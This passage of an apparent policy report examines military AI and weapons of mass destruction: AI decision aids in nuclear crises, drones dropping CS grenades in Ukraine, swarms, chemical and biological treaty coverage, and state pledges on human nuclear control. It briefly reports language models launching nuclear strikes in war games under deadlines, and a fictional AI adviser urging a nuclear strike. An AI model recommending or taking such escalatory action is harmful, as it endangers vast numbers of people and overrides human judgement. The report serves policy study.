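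Automation bias could lead officers to accept bad advice from AI, though training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public who had help from an algorithm or a human analyst in identifying military targets. The cadets' training seemed to make them more likely to use AI appropriately, but the survey could not prove it. Identifying a target is also much simpler than judging whether a nuclear threat would make an enemy back down.

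The players in these games faced no real consequences, so it is unfair to compare the models with the leaders who have avoided nuclear war since 1945. Humans use nuclear weapons in games too. Proud Prophet, an American war game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) cites this game and proposes experimental war games to study decision-support AI. In such an experiment, researchers could give many human staffs the same crisis, provide half of them with an AI aid, and compare their choices.

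### How much time is left for judgement

Faster software does not necessarily leave a leader with less time. In an invented example, a government in a conventional war expects an attack on its missile bases in six hours and must decide whether to disperse the missiles, issue a nuclear threat or wait. Its staff needs four hours to analyse the situation and draft options, and its forces need an hour to carry out an order. That leaves the leader one hour to decide, which an AI aid could change.

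| | No AI aid | Only this side has one | Both sides have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the expected attack | 6 hours | 6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Analysis and drafting of options | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Carrying out the order | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Left for judgement | 1 hour | 4 hours | 30 minutes |

An aid that does four hours of staff work in one gives the leader three more hours to decide. But if the enemy uses a similar aid to prepare its attack, the attack may come three and a half hours sooner, leaving the leader half an hour less than before either side had AI. The leader gains time only if the staff's aid saves more time than the enemy's aid takes away.

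Once a missile is in flight, the enemy's planning software cannot shorten its flight time. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the work of assessing the warning and preparing options from 12 minutes to 6, the leader gains 6 minutes to decide. This is the best argument for the faster options that Strategic Command wants. The time saved would be especially valuable to neighbours such as India and Pakistan, which SIPRI notes have less time to decide because missile flight times between them are short.

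The leader also has to use the extra time to think, but a commander with a finished plan may prefer to act early and surprise the enemy. Checking the software's work takes time too. If the staff needs two hours to check an analysis that the aid produced in one, the aid in the example saves only one hour instead of three. A staff that skips the check saves all three hours but doesn't know whether the analysis is right.

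The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* claims that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems meant to shorten the time between detection and decision. That goes beyond what is publicly known about most of them. But armed forces have a strong incentive to adopt such systems, because each fears being slower than its adversary. Time pressure could also affect what a model recommends. An officer who tells a model that an attack is two hours away is giving it the kind of deadline under which GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes in Payne's games.

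### Can AI help planners avoid escalation?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thinks planners should use AI because nuclear escalation is so dangerous. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes letting AI choose targets or decide on nuclear use. But he wants the Pentagon to use it to model how an adversary might respond to each American option, and to treat the result as one input among several.

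His example is a conventional American attack that destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan. A model might estimate a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance that it would destroy the base on Guam with a nuclear weapon and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

This is a good argument, and it points the opposite way from most of the war games. Planners already guess how an enemy will react, often without writing the guess down. If software showed them a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation, they might well drop a strike they had thought purely conventional. An aid could then make nuclear war less likely even if its estimates were rough. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes the related point that one should judge such tools against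 what human planners manage without them.

The percentages could also mislead planners, who might accept a 12% risk for one strike and then approve several more like it. After ten strikes that each carried an independent 12% risk, the chance of at least one nuclear response would be 72%. The exact figures may also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a fictional AI adviser that recommends a nuclear demonstration strike to a president, with "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness". The article argues that simply moving conventional decision aids into nuclear command would create unacceptable risk.

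Leo Keay makes a more modest case in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He wants models to map possible routes to escalation and does not expect them to predict which one a government will take. He supplied a model with material on doctrine, history and war games, then ran hundreds of simulations of future wars between the United States and its rivals. The simulated leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, before their country's survival was at stake, and they usually kept the strikes limited.

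Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the simulations also drew on insights from war games and human exercises. The article does not publish the results of individual runs. Keay and Peters had also already recommended AI for studying limited nuclear war in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (Keay and Peters, 2025), so they are not independent sources.

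Peters says the case depends on whether AI can predict an adversary's response better than humans can. The war with Iran provided a partial test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 42 checkable questions at 11 moments in the early part of the war, giving them only the news available at the time. The models often reasoned well about military and economic pressures, but at first they expected the war to be contained quickly. They were also less reliable on political signals among several governments, and the Hainan question is mostly about such signals.

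Better evidence would come from comparing the accuracy of a model's forecasts with that of experienced human forecasters on events that happen fairly often, such as mobilisations, retaliatory strikes and ceasefires. When the model gives such events a 10% chance, about one in ten should occur. Nobody can check its nuclear forecasts this way, because ruling out a 10% chance of nuclear use in a certain kind of crisis, with the usual 95% confidence, would take about 29 such crises without a nuclear strike. A controlled war game would be more practical. The scenario would include several routes to nuclear war, and the game would test whether staffs with the aid notice and avoid more of them than staffs without it.

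## How could conventional military AI contribute to chemical or biological attacks?

Conventional military AI is most likely to contribute to a chemical or biological attack through drones. Drones appear to have dropped chemical munitions in Ukraine, but no public evidence shows that AI played any part. Almost everything known about this kind of spillover concerns chemical weapons, and there is no comparable case for biological weapons.

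### Drones and chemical munitions in Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has sent experts on three visits at Ukraine's request to examine evidence from the front. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that they confirmed CS, a type of tear gas, in several battlefield samples. Police use CS for riot control, but the Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare.

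The report on the first visit, OPCW (2024), describes an incident near the village of Illinka. Five Ukrainian border guards heard a drone approach and, a few minutes later, heard something hit the ground. A soldier found a grenade in the trench, noticed a pungent smell and left with watering eyes. Two laboratories separately found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. OPCW (2025) reports that on the second visit the experts received grenades from dugouts at two other positions, and that these also contained CS.

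The third visit produced the clearest link to a drone. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) explains that in February 2025 a border guard near Mariivka intercepted the video from an approaching first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera. The guard's commander shot at the drone from about 30 metres away, and it came down and burned. Soldiers found two grenades with the wreck, both containing CS or its chemical traces. One laboratory also found a very small amount on the drone's frame.

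Neither of these detailed accounts mentions AI. The intercepted video suggests that a person was flying the drone at Mariivka, although some drones of this type can finish an attack by themselves. The OPCW's experts identified the drone's main parts and tested the frame for chemicals but did not study the wreck further, so their work does not show whether AI played a role.

The OPCW has not said who dropped the grenades. Its standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria, and member states would have to agree on a similar one for Ukraine. Several governments have blamed Russia. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions after finding that Russian forces had used riot-control agents and a choking agent from the First World War, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Britain has also imposed sanctions. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th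 session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites Dutch and German intelligence services, which concluded that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons.

Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals too, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW to send experts. The Russian state media outlet Sputnik reported in *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026) that talks about the visit were still going on in late November 2026.

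Ukraine says it has recorded more than 12,500 Russian chemical incidents (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*, 2026). In a separate statement on new technology, Ukraine said that drones place small amounts of chemicals precisely enough to drive soldiers out of trenches, and that such small, local attacks are hard to document. Ukraine praised the OPCW's working group on AI in that statement but did not claim that Russia had used AI in the attacks, though it had every reason to mention this if it had evidence.

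As the Ukrainian cases show, soldiers can put a gas grenade on a drone that normally carries explosives, and they need no new aircraft or flying skills to do so. If an army later gives its drones AI navigation or target recognition for conventional attacks, those functions will probably work with a chemical payload too.

### What would a swarm add?

In a drone swarm, the drones communicate with one another and change their behaviour without waiting for an operator. A large group of drones that people steer individually is not a swarm, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the line between the two is not always clear. In May 2021, Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*.

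Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, two American specialists in unconventional weapons, studied in 2018 how drone swarms could affect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *Drones of Mass Destruction*, their summary of the study for War on the Rocks, they expect swarms to help chemical and biological attackers more than defenders. Armed forces have often found these weapons unreliable, because weather and terrain affect them and protective equipment can prevent much of the harm. A swarm could observe and react to local conditions, and coordinate a chemical attack closely with a conventional one.

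Kallenborn and Bleek worry that this would also weaken the taboo against these weapons. Part of the moral objection is that they harm people nobody meant to attack. In 1968, wind carried nerve agent from an American test site in Utah to nearby land and killed thousands of sheep. The public reaction contributed to the review that led President Nixon to end the country's biological weapons program. If swarms made these weapons more precise, some governments might find them easier to justify.

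Ukraine provides mixed evidence for this worry. The reported attacks led to sanctions and condemnation even though they were small and aimed at soldiers. But Ukraine's count of incidents has kept rising, so the condemnation does not seem to have stopped the attacks.

Swarms are less useful for some purposes. Kallenborn and Bleek think better delivery would change little for nuclear weapons, which are already destructive enough to deter an enemy. In a later study, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) points out that a swarm is noisy, easy to see and likely to leave wreckage. A government that wants to kill one person secretly, or to deny an attack afterwards, would do better with a single drone or none. Swarms also depend on radio links that an enemy can jam, and their coordination software is hard to build. Kallenborn expects armed groups to find this especially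 difficult, though they can already buy software for controlling several drones at once.

Drones can also help defenders. They could search for hidden weapons facilities, find toxic clouds, map contaminated areas for rescuers and help with the cleanup, all without endangering a crew. Kallenborn and Bleek consider these uses less important than the offensive ones, because chemical and biological attacks are rare and reliable detectors may not fit on small drones.

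The features that make drones useful for defense also make them open to misuse. A drone that can find its way through a dangerous area and coordinate with others could do so for an attacker, and one designed for decontamination already carries and releases a substance. However, giving up defensive drones would do little to prevent an attack, since ordinary drones are widely available. The OPCW is exploring drones for its own monitoring and emergency work and studying how armed groups might misuse them.

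### Scientific knowledge on military networks

Armed forces can also acquire relevant scientific knowledge without seeking it. A general-purpose language model learns chemistry and biology from the same training text that enables it to write reports. When a military installs one for office work or intelligence summaries, it also gives its staff access to that knowledge. Very few users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, for example, need to know about toxic chemicals.

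Technical help from a military AI model would probably matter more to a dishonest individual than to a government. A state with a secret weapons program can employ its own scientists, while an employee with a grudge may have nobody to ask. Military networks usually record who is using them, which should discourage some misuse. A model may also refuse dangerous requests, although a military customer might negotiate looser restrictions.

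A buyer may also know little about a model's chemical risks. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter on these weapons, osint4cbrne argues that AI safety tests measure biological risk in detail but mostly neglect chemical weapons. The OPCW's concerns about AI misuse go beyond scientific advice to include the development of new toxic substances, cyberattacks on chemical plants and the malicious use of automated weapon systems (OPCW, 2025).

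Hazard-prediction software might also be reused. Armed forces use it to estimate where a toxic release will spread, so that commanders can warn people and move them to safety. An attacker might want the same estimates to know who would be exposed. Such programs existed long before today's AI, but AI could make them faster and connect them to the maps and planning tools that a headquarters uses every day, which might give more people access to them.

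A military can reduce this risk by giving only its protection specialists the full software and everyone else a simple warning map. There is no well-documented case of anyone using a military language model or defensive hazard software to prepare a chemical or biological attack.

### How a false finding could lead to retaliation

AI could also cause harm by wrongly reporting that an enemy has used chemical or biological weapons. Suppose a sensor near the front detects an irritant, soldiers post about a strange smell, and a hospital admits several people with breathing problems. A language model might combine these reports into a short summary that describes a chemical attack. The irritant could have come from smoke, a damaged factory or tear gas, but a commander reading the summary might not know how weak the evidence was.

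Early information about a possible chemical attack can be uncertain. In April 2022, Ukraine's Azov battalion said that a Russian drone had dropped a "poisonous substance" on soldiers and civilians in Mariupol. Arab News reported the next day that the OPCW was concerned but described the claim as unconfirmed. Shelling reportedly aimed at chemical plants in Ukraine was another possible source of toxic fumes. A person or program summarising such news could easily omit that the claim was unconfirmed.

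It may be even harder to tell whether an enemy is preparing an attack. Troops who put on masks and receive medical supplies may be about to use a chemical weapon, or they may fear that the other side will. Real preparations are rare, so a system trained to find them has few examples to learn from. As with the Chinese ship, most of its alarms could be false even if it rarely misjudged a unit.

Governments may react long before investigators finish their work. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in April 2018, a week after the chemical attack on Douma. The OPCW published its findings on Mariivka 16 weeks after the incident there. In January 2026, after almost two years of work on the case, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

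A false finding about chemical weapons could also make the public much more willing to support a war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans thought the United States should become militarily involved in Syria. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people, and to 70% if it lost control of them. The poll asked about a hypothetical event, however, and President Obama did not order strikes when a large chemical attack took place the following year.

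False findings about chemical and biological weapons can arise without AI. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had them. There is no public case of AI producing such a finding, but the Chinese ship incident shows how one could reach commanders. Retaliation for a falsely reported attack would probably be conventional, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to respond with chemical weapons. Nuclear retaliation is less likely but possible. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows it after an attack with other weapons of mass destruction, which normally include chemical weapons. However, Russia has repeatedly accused Ukraine of chemical attacks without responding with nuclear weapons.

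If two laboratories find CS in the same grenade, it almost certainly contained CS, but their tests cannot show who put the grenade where soldiers found it. Russia relies on this limit when it complains, according to its state news agency TASS, that Ukraine alone collected the samples from Mariivka. The OPCW partly addressed this problem by interviewing witnesses, checking the times and places recorded in digital files, and examining how Ukraine had handled the evidence. An AI system that only counted the two positive laboratory results would miss the most disputed part of the case.

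AI could also prevent some false accusations. Kallenborn and Bleek suggest that a group of drones could carry different kinds of detector, so that readings from one could show that another had given a false alarm. The newsletter osint4cbrne notes that the OPCW's working group expects AI to help check reports of attacks. This help would be most useful if investigators could see the original sensor readings and sources, not just the AI's conclusion.

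### Would a state losing to AI-assisted forces use these weapons?

A government that could not match an enemy's AI might turn to chemical or biological weapons because they seemed cheaper than catching up. It might also hope to frighten the enemy into stopping. The evidence that this would happen is very limited.

The closest support is Ukraine's statement to the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia increased its chemical attacks because of a "lack of rapid success". That is one side's explanation of its enemy's motives, and it is not about AI. Ukraine also said that Russian forces received a new type of gas grenade at the end of 2023, so easier supply could explain part of the increase.

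The way Russia reportedly uses these grenades suggests a different motive. Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons* explains that the gas drives Ukrainian soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. If so, effective conventional drones make tear gas more useful, and AI that made drones better at hitting people in the open could strengthen the incentive to use it. An army with good military AI might then have as much reason to use chemical munitions as an army that was losing to such AI.

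A government that is losing a war does not always use its chemical weapons. In 1991, before military AI existed in its present form, Iraq was losing badly to an American-led coalition with much better technology, but it did not use its chemical weapons against coalition troops. Historians disagree about the reasons, which may include fear of American retaliation, the speed of the defeat and the coalition's protective equipment.

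Chemical and biological weapons are also of little use against many AI-assisted forces. They do not harm drones or software, and soldiers far from the front are difficult to reach. A government could attack a nearby city instead, but that would risk bringing other countries into the war. Biological weapons may act too slowly to save an army that is already collapsing. Provocation is therefore a weaker concern here than for nuclear weapons, which a losing state could use to destroy bases and command posts immediately.

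### Are autonomous swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Some researchers argue that a swarm could be a weapon of mass destruction even if it carried only bullets or explosives. Kallenborn makes this case only for armed, fully autonomous swarms, which move and choose targets without human control. If he is right, conventional military AI could produce such a weapon without anyone adding a nuclear, chemical or biological payload.

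There is no agreed definition to settle the matter. A review that Kallenborn cites found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. He therefore compares swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in three ways:

- **Amount of harm:** A large enough swarm could kill as many people as some existing weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn gives the example of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles.
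- **Ability to spare civilians:** He argues that a fully autonomous swarm could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to fight.
- **Way of causing harm:** Swarms do not qualify on this point, because bullets and explosives work in the usual way. Chemical weapons, by contrast, poison people, and biological weapons make them ill.

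The term's history gives his argument some support. Defence and Security traces its first known use to 1937, when the Archbishop of Canterbury applied it to the conventional bombing of Guernica in Spain. In 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted a definition that covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, as well as future weapons with comparable destructive effects.

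However, harm alone is too broad a test. Ten thousand ordinary bombs could also kill huge numbers of people, but governments do not usually call a bomber fleet a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn recognises that a swarm with only one armed drone would hardly qualify, so he proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. Governments would still have to agree on a threshold.

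The argument about civilians depends on how good the software is. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, since a machine feels no fear and can risk waiting before it fires. Kallenborn accepts that technology may reduce the problem, but replied in 2020 that machines were far from having the necessary judgement. Vision software has improved greatly since then, though recognising a rifle is still much easier than understanding why someone is holding it. If a software update solved the problem, a swarm might no longer be a weapon of mass destruction. Armies could also use autonomous swarms only against ships at sea or other drones, where few civilians would be at risk.

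Critics described in War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* also object that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is misleading, because it made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Kallenborn replies that the 2012 poll asked specifically about chemical weapons and still found a large rise in support for intervention. But the poll did not test the broader phrase, so it cannot show whether that wording would have frightened people more.

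Kallenborn hopes the label would discourage states from building these swarms and encourage them to negotiate limits. The label could also make a war more dangerous. If Russia accepted it, an attack on its territory by an autonomous swarm with ordinary explosives might fall under the part of its nuclear doctrine that covers weapons of mass destruction. Governments could avoid this risk by negotiating specific limits on autonomous swarms without putting them in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

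## Do the treaties on chemical and biological weapons cover AI-assisted use?

A chemical or biological attack is illegal whether or not AI helps to plan or guide it. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention do not mention AI, but they still apply because they define the banned weapons mainly by their intended use. The treaties restrict the software itself less. A state can lawfully own nearly every program that could help with such an attack, and nobody routinely checks how states use these programs.

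### The general-purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It bans any toxic chemical or biological agent by its intended purpose rather than by a fixed list. A toxic chemical is one whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

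A water company may therefore own tonnes of chlorine, but a single cylinder becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to drop it on people, whether a pilot, a timer or a neural network releases it.

The Convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors monitor. A poison on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the organisation's working group on AI, cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. The Convention would ban making any of these molecules to hurt people, but inspectors might not know to look for them.

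Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that no protective, medical or other peaceful purpose can justify. The rule covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which would include toxins designed with the help of AI.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains. In 1996 the Convention's members agreed that use would effectively violate Article I too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances".

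### A drone with a chemical payload

Suppose an army takes a drone that normally carries explosives and fits it with a dispenser full of nerve agent. The agent is itself a chemical weapon. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through such chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions and devices. The dispenser clearly qualifies. The drone and its navigation software probably do not if their makers built them to deliver explosives. A program written to choose when to open the dispenser would be a harder case, because the Convention does not say whether "equipment" includes software.

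These distinctions matter mainly before the attack, when a state can buy thousands of drones that would need only a dispenser to deliver a chemical. They hardly affect the legality of the attack itself, because the ban on use applies anyway.

The biological treaty has the same difficulty. It bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" to use biological agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland joined with a reservation that it would decide for itself which items this covered, because hardly any were specific to biological warfare. The United States objected. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), summarises the American view that the ban covers an item if its design shows that it could have no other use, or that it was intended to be capable of this use. The ICRC adds that few items would meet either test. A crop-spraying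 drone would not, though it might if engineers had retrained its software to spread a biological agent over a town.

The chemical treaty bans the use of riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but does not define that phrase. The ban covers dropping tear gas into enemy trenches, as in Ukraine. A 1975 American presidential order still allows US forces to use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as rescuing downed aircrew, but other governments dispute that the treaty permits this.

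### A planning tool that suggests a banned option

A commander might ask a planning model how to clear a network of tunnels and get chlorine as one of ten suggestions. The model cannot breach a treaty, because treaties bind states and, through their national laws, people and companies. Staff officers who reject the suggestion have probably done nothing wrong either.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons. It does not define preparations, but assigning a unit and drafting orders for a chlorine attack would surely count, even if the army did not yet own any chlorine. An army that entered chemical munitions into its planning software as weapons of its own would also have difficulty justifying this under the convention. Entering an enemy's chemical munitions is different, because planners need that information to protect their troops.

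The Biological Weapons Convention does not ban preparations for an attack, so a staff that planned a biological attack but had no agent and no means of delivery might not violate the express terms of Article I. But the plan could make it illegal for the same state to keep an agent that it described as defensive, because the plan would be strong evidence that the agent had no peaceful justification.

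The two treaties also differ on helping others. Under the chemical treaty, a state may not assist anyone "in any way" with a banned activity, which includes helping an armed group or a foreign army plan an attack. The biological treaty bans assistance with making or acquiring the weapons, but is less clear about helping someone use weapons they already have. A state that sold ordinary planning software without knowing that the buyer had plans for chemical weapons would probably not be assisting. That would be much harder to argue if the state learned of the plans and kept supplying updates.

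### A hazard model used for attack

Both treaties allow defensive work, so a state may own hazard-prediction software. If an officer used it to plan a chemical attack, the calculation would count as a prohibited military preparation under the chemical treaty, though the code and the resulting map might be the same as in defensive work.

An investigator would have to find out what the officer was trying to do. The program's records might help, for example by showing whether the people in the cloud's path were the officer's own troops or the enemy's. But even this could be ambiguous, because defenders have good reason to look for their own vulnerabilities by planning attacks from the enemy's point of view.

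An investigator might also never see the records. Any member of the chemical treaty can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, but none ever has. The rules for these visits let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers.

### What the exceptions leave open

The law-enforcement exception is the easiest to abuse with conventional military equipment. The chemical treaty does not define law enforcement or reserve it for the police. An army occupying a town may use tear gas against rioters but not against enemy soldiers, and a drone bought to use it on rioters can also use it on soldiers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the treaty's members voted to treat the spraying of chemicals that act on the central nervous system as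 inconsistent with law enforcement. That narrowed the exception, but it still allows tear gas.

The exception for defensive research matters more in biology. In the late 1990s, a CIA project called Clear Vision built and tested copies of a Soviet biological bomblet, without live agent, to learn how to defend against it. Critics argued that this was illegal because Article I makes an exception for protective work with agents but not for delivery devices. A similar team today could simulate drones delivering an agent. The critics' objection would not apply because the team would build no device, but it might still learn much of what an attacker needs to know.

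The biological treaty also has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Even under the chemical treaty, which has inspectors, experts have not named who used tear gas in Ukraine, although the UK government argues that their existing mandates allow them to do so.

### Legal reviews and software updates

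Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Many other states have no regular review procedure, and those that do rarely publish the results.

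A change in a weapon's purpose should lead to a new legal review. If lawyers approved a drone for explosives and the army later wants it to carry a chemical dispenser, the combination is a new weapon and should fail the review. The review works when the request goes through a procurement office, but not when soldiers attach a gas grenade in a workshop near the front, because nobody asks the lawyers.

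Software updates can go unreviewed because their effects are hard to see. An update may let a drone recognise new kinds of target or give a planning model much better knowledge of chemistry, but the aircraft looks the same and the supplier may call the update maintenance. The people who install it may not know what has changed, especially if the model gained the ability from general training unrelated to weapons. Planning software might never have been reviewed at all, since some militaries do not regard it as a weapon or a means of warfare.

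Armies cannot conduct a legal review of every bug fix, but they could require a new review when an update changes what a system can carry, what it may attack or what kinds of action it may recommend. They could also test whether each new planning model proposes banned weapons. Even then, a review normally considers how the military expects to use a system, not every way someone could misuse it, so a defensive hazard model would probably pass. Reviews mainly help governments that want to obey the law avoid breaking it by accident.

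### Armed groups and Resolution 1540

The conventions bind states, which must pass laws against banned activities by people under their control. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, extends a similar duty to every UN member, including states outside the chemical treaty such as Egypt and North Korea. Members must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for them to produce, acquire or use such weapons. The duty also covers helping or financing an attempt, so a programmer who knowingly adapted a drone's software for a chemical attack should face prosecution in any member state.

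The resolution also covers means of delivery, including "unmanned systems", but only those "specially designed" for these weapons. Like the conventions, it leaves out the ordinary drone that an armed group is most likely to buy. States must also control related technology, but the resolution leaves much of the detail to existing treaties and national control lists. How well it works depends on each country's police, customs officers and courts.

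### AI at the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW's 15-member working group on AI worked throughout 2025. Its terms of reference listed six technical areas: planning how to make chemicals, automated laboratories, data quality, predicting chemical properties, combining sensor readings, and training. None covers planning an attack or guiding a weapon. The group's report acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

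One of the group's 16 recommendations is to list warning signs of misuse, such as anonymous access to platforms that plan chemical synthesis, or unusual questions on them. These signs could help catch someone trying to make a nerve agent, but they would not catch an army that already had tear gas and used its normal targeting software to decide where to drop it.

The recommendations on verification are more practical. Member states regularly declare their relevant chemical activities to the OPCW. The group wants AI to digitise and translate these declarations and extract the data, with an expert reviewing every record. Software could then look for inconsistencies, for example between a state's declarations in different years. The group also recommends research on combining different kinds of chemical sensor, and warns that an adversary might design a chemical that an AI detector would mistake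 for something harmless.

Member states still have to decide what to do with this advice. According to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group left political questions to them and to the organisation's Director-General. In a March statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, India (2026) asked for consultations on the recommendations and wanted members to examine data security, human oversight and cost. In September, China hosted a four-day workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou. People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) quotes a vice minister who offered to help develop AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to support developing countries.

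### The American proposal on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had shown little interest in verification since. Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to worry less about the details and use the political opening, in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

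The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a specialist blog post by someone who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, found no concept note and no American working paper for the December 2025 talks. The United States instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested there that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how to make such a system reliable.

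DiNanno's ideas are useful, but they would not amount to verification. AI can check states' reports against scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. It cannot show what happens inside a laboratory that a state has left out of its reports, and much of the work in a weapons laboratory looks like vaccine research. As in the search for suspicious ships, most of the alarms would probably be false, and somebody would have to visit the site to find out. The treaty gives nobody the right to make that visit.

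The wider negotiations have also gone slowly. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025, which ended after one day. The working group on strengthening the treaty needed three more weeks of talks in 2026. In August 2026 delegates made progress on a body to review scientific developments but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had seven subjects to settle, including compliance and verification, and five negotiating days left before the group reports to a review conference in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that, as the December session began, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance.

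## What have states promised about AI and nuclear weapons, and what do the promises leave out?

No treaty stops the nine nuclear-armed states from using AI in nuclear planning. Five of them have promised that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises rule out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself. They have much less effect on the conventional military AI that shapes what leaders know before they decide, and they do not limit conventional attacks that might frighten an adversary into using its nuclear weapons.

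### The wording of the promises

The United States, Britain and France made the first of these promises in July 2022, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the paper's main passage, they promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). They also described procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. As Shanahan points out, the working paper never mentions AI.

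The three governments did not explain which actions are critical, so each can decide how much of the work before a decision its promise covers. Strategic Command's 2025 promise to Congress used similar wording and left the same gap.

The United States put the same wording into the first draft of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before launching the declaration that November. American officials had found in talks with allies that the subject needed "much more discussion".

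The wording appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in September 2024. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. Neither the United States nor China signed the final declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

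China had not joined either of the earlier texts, but on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a real step, though the commitment is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers only the decision, not the information used to make it.

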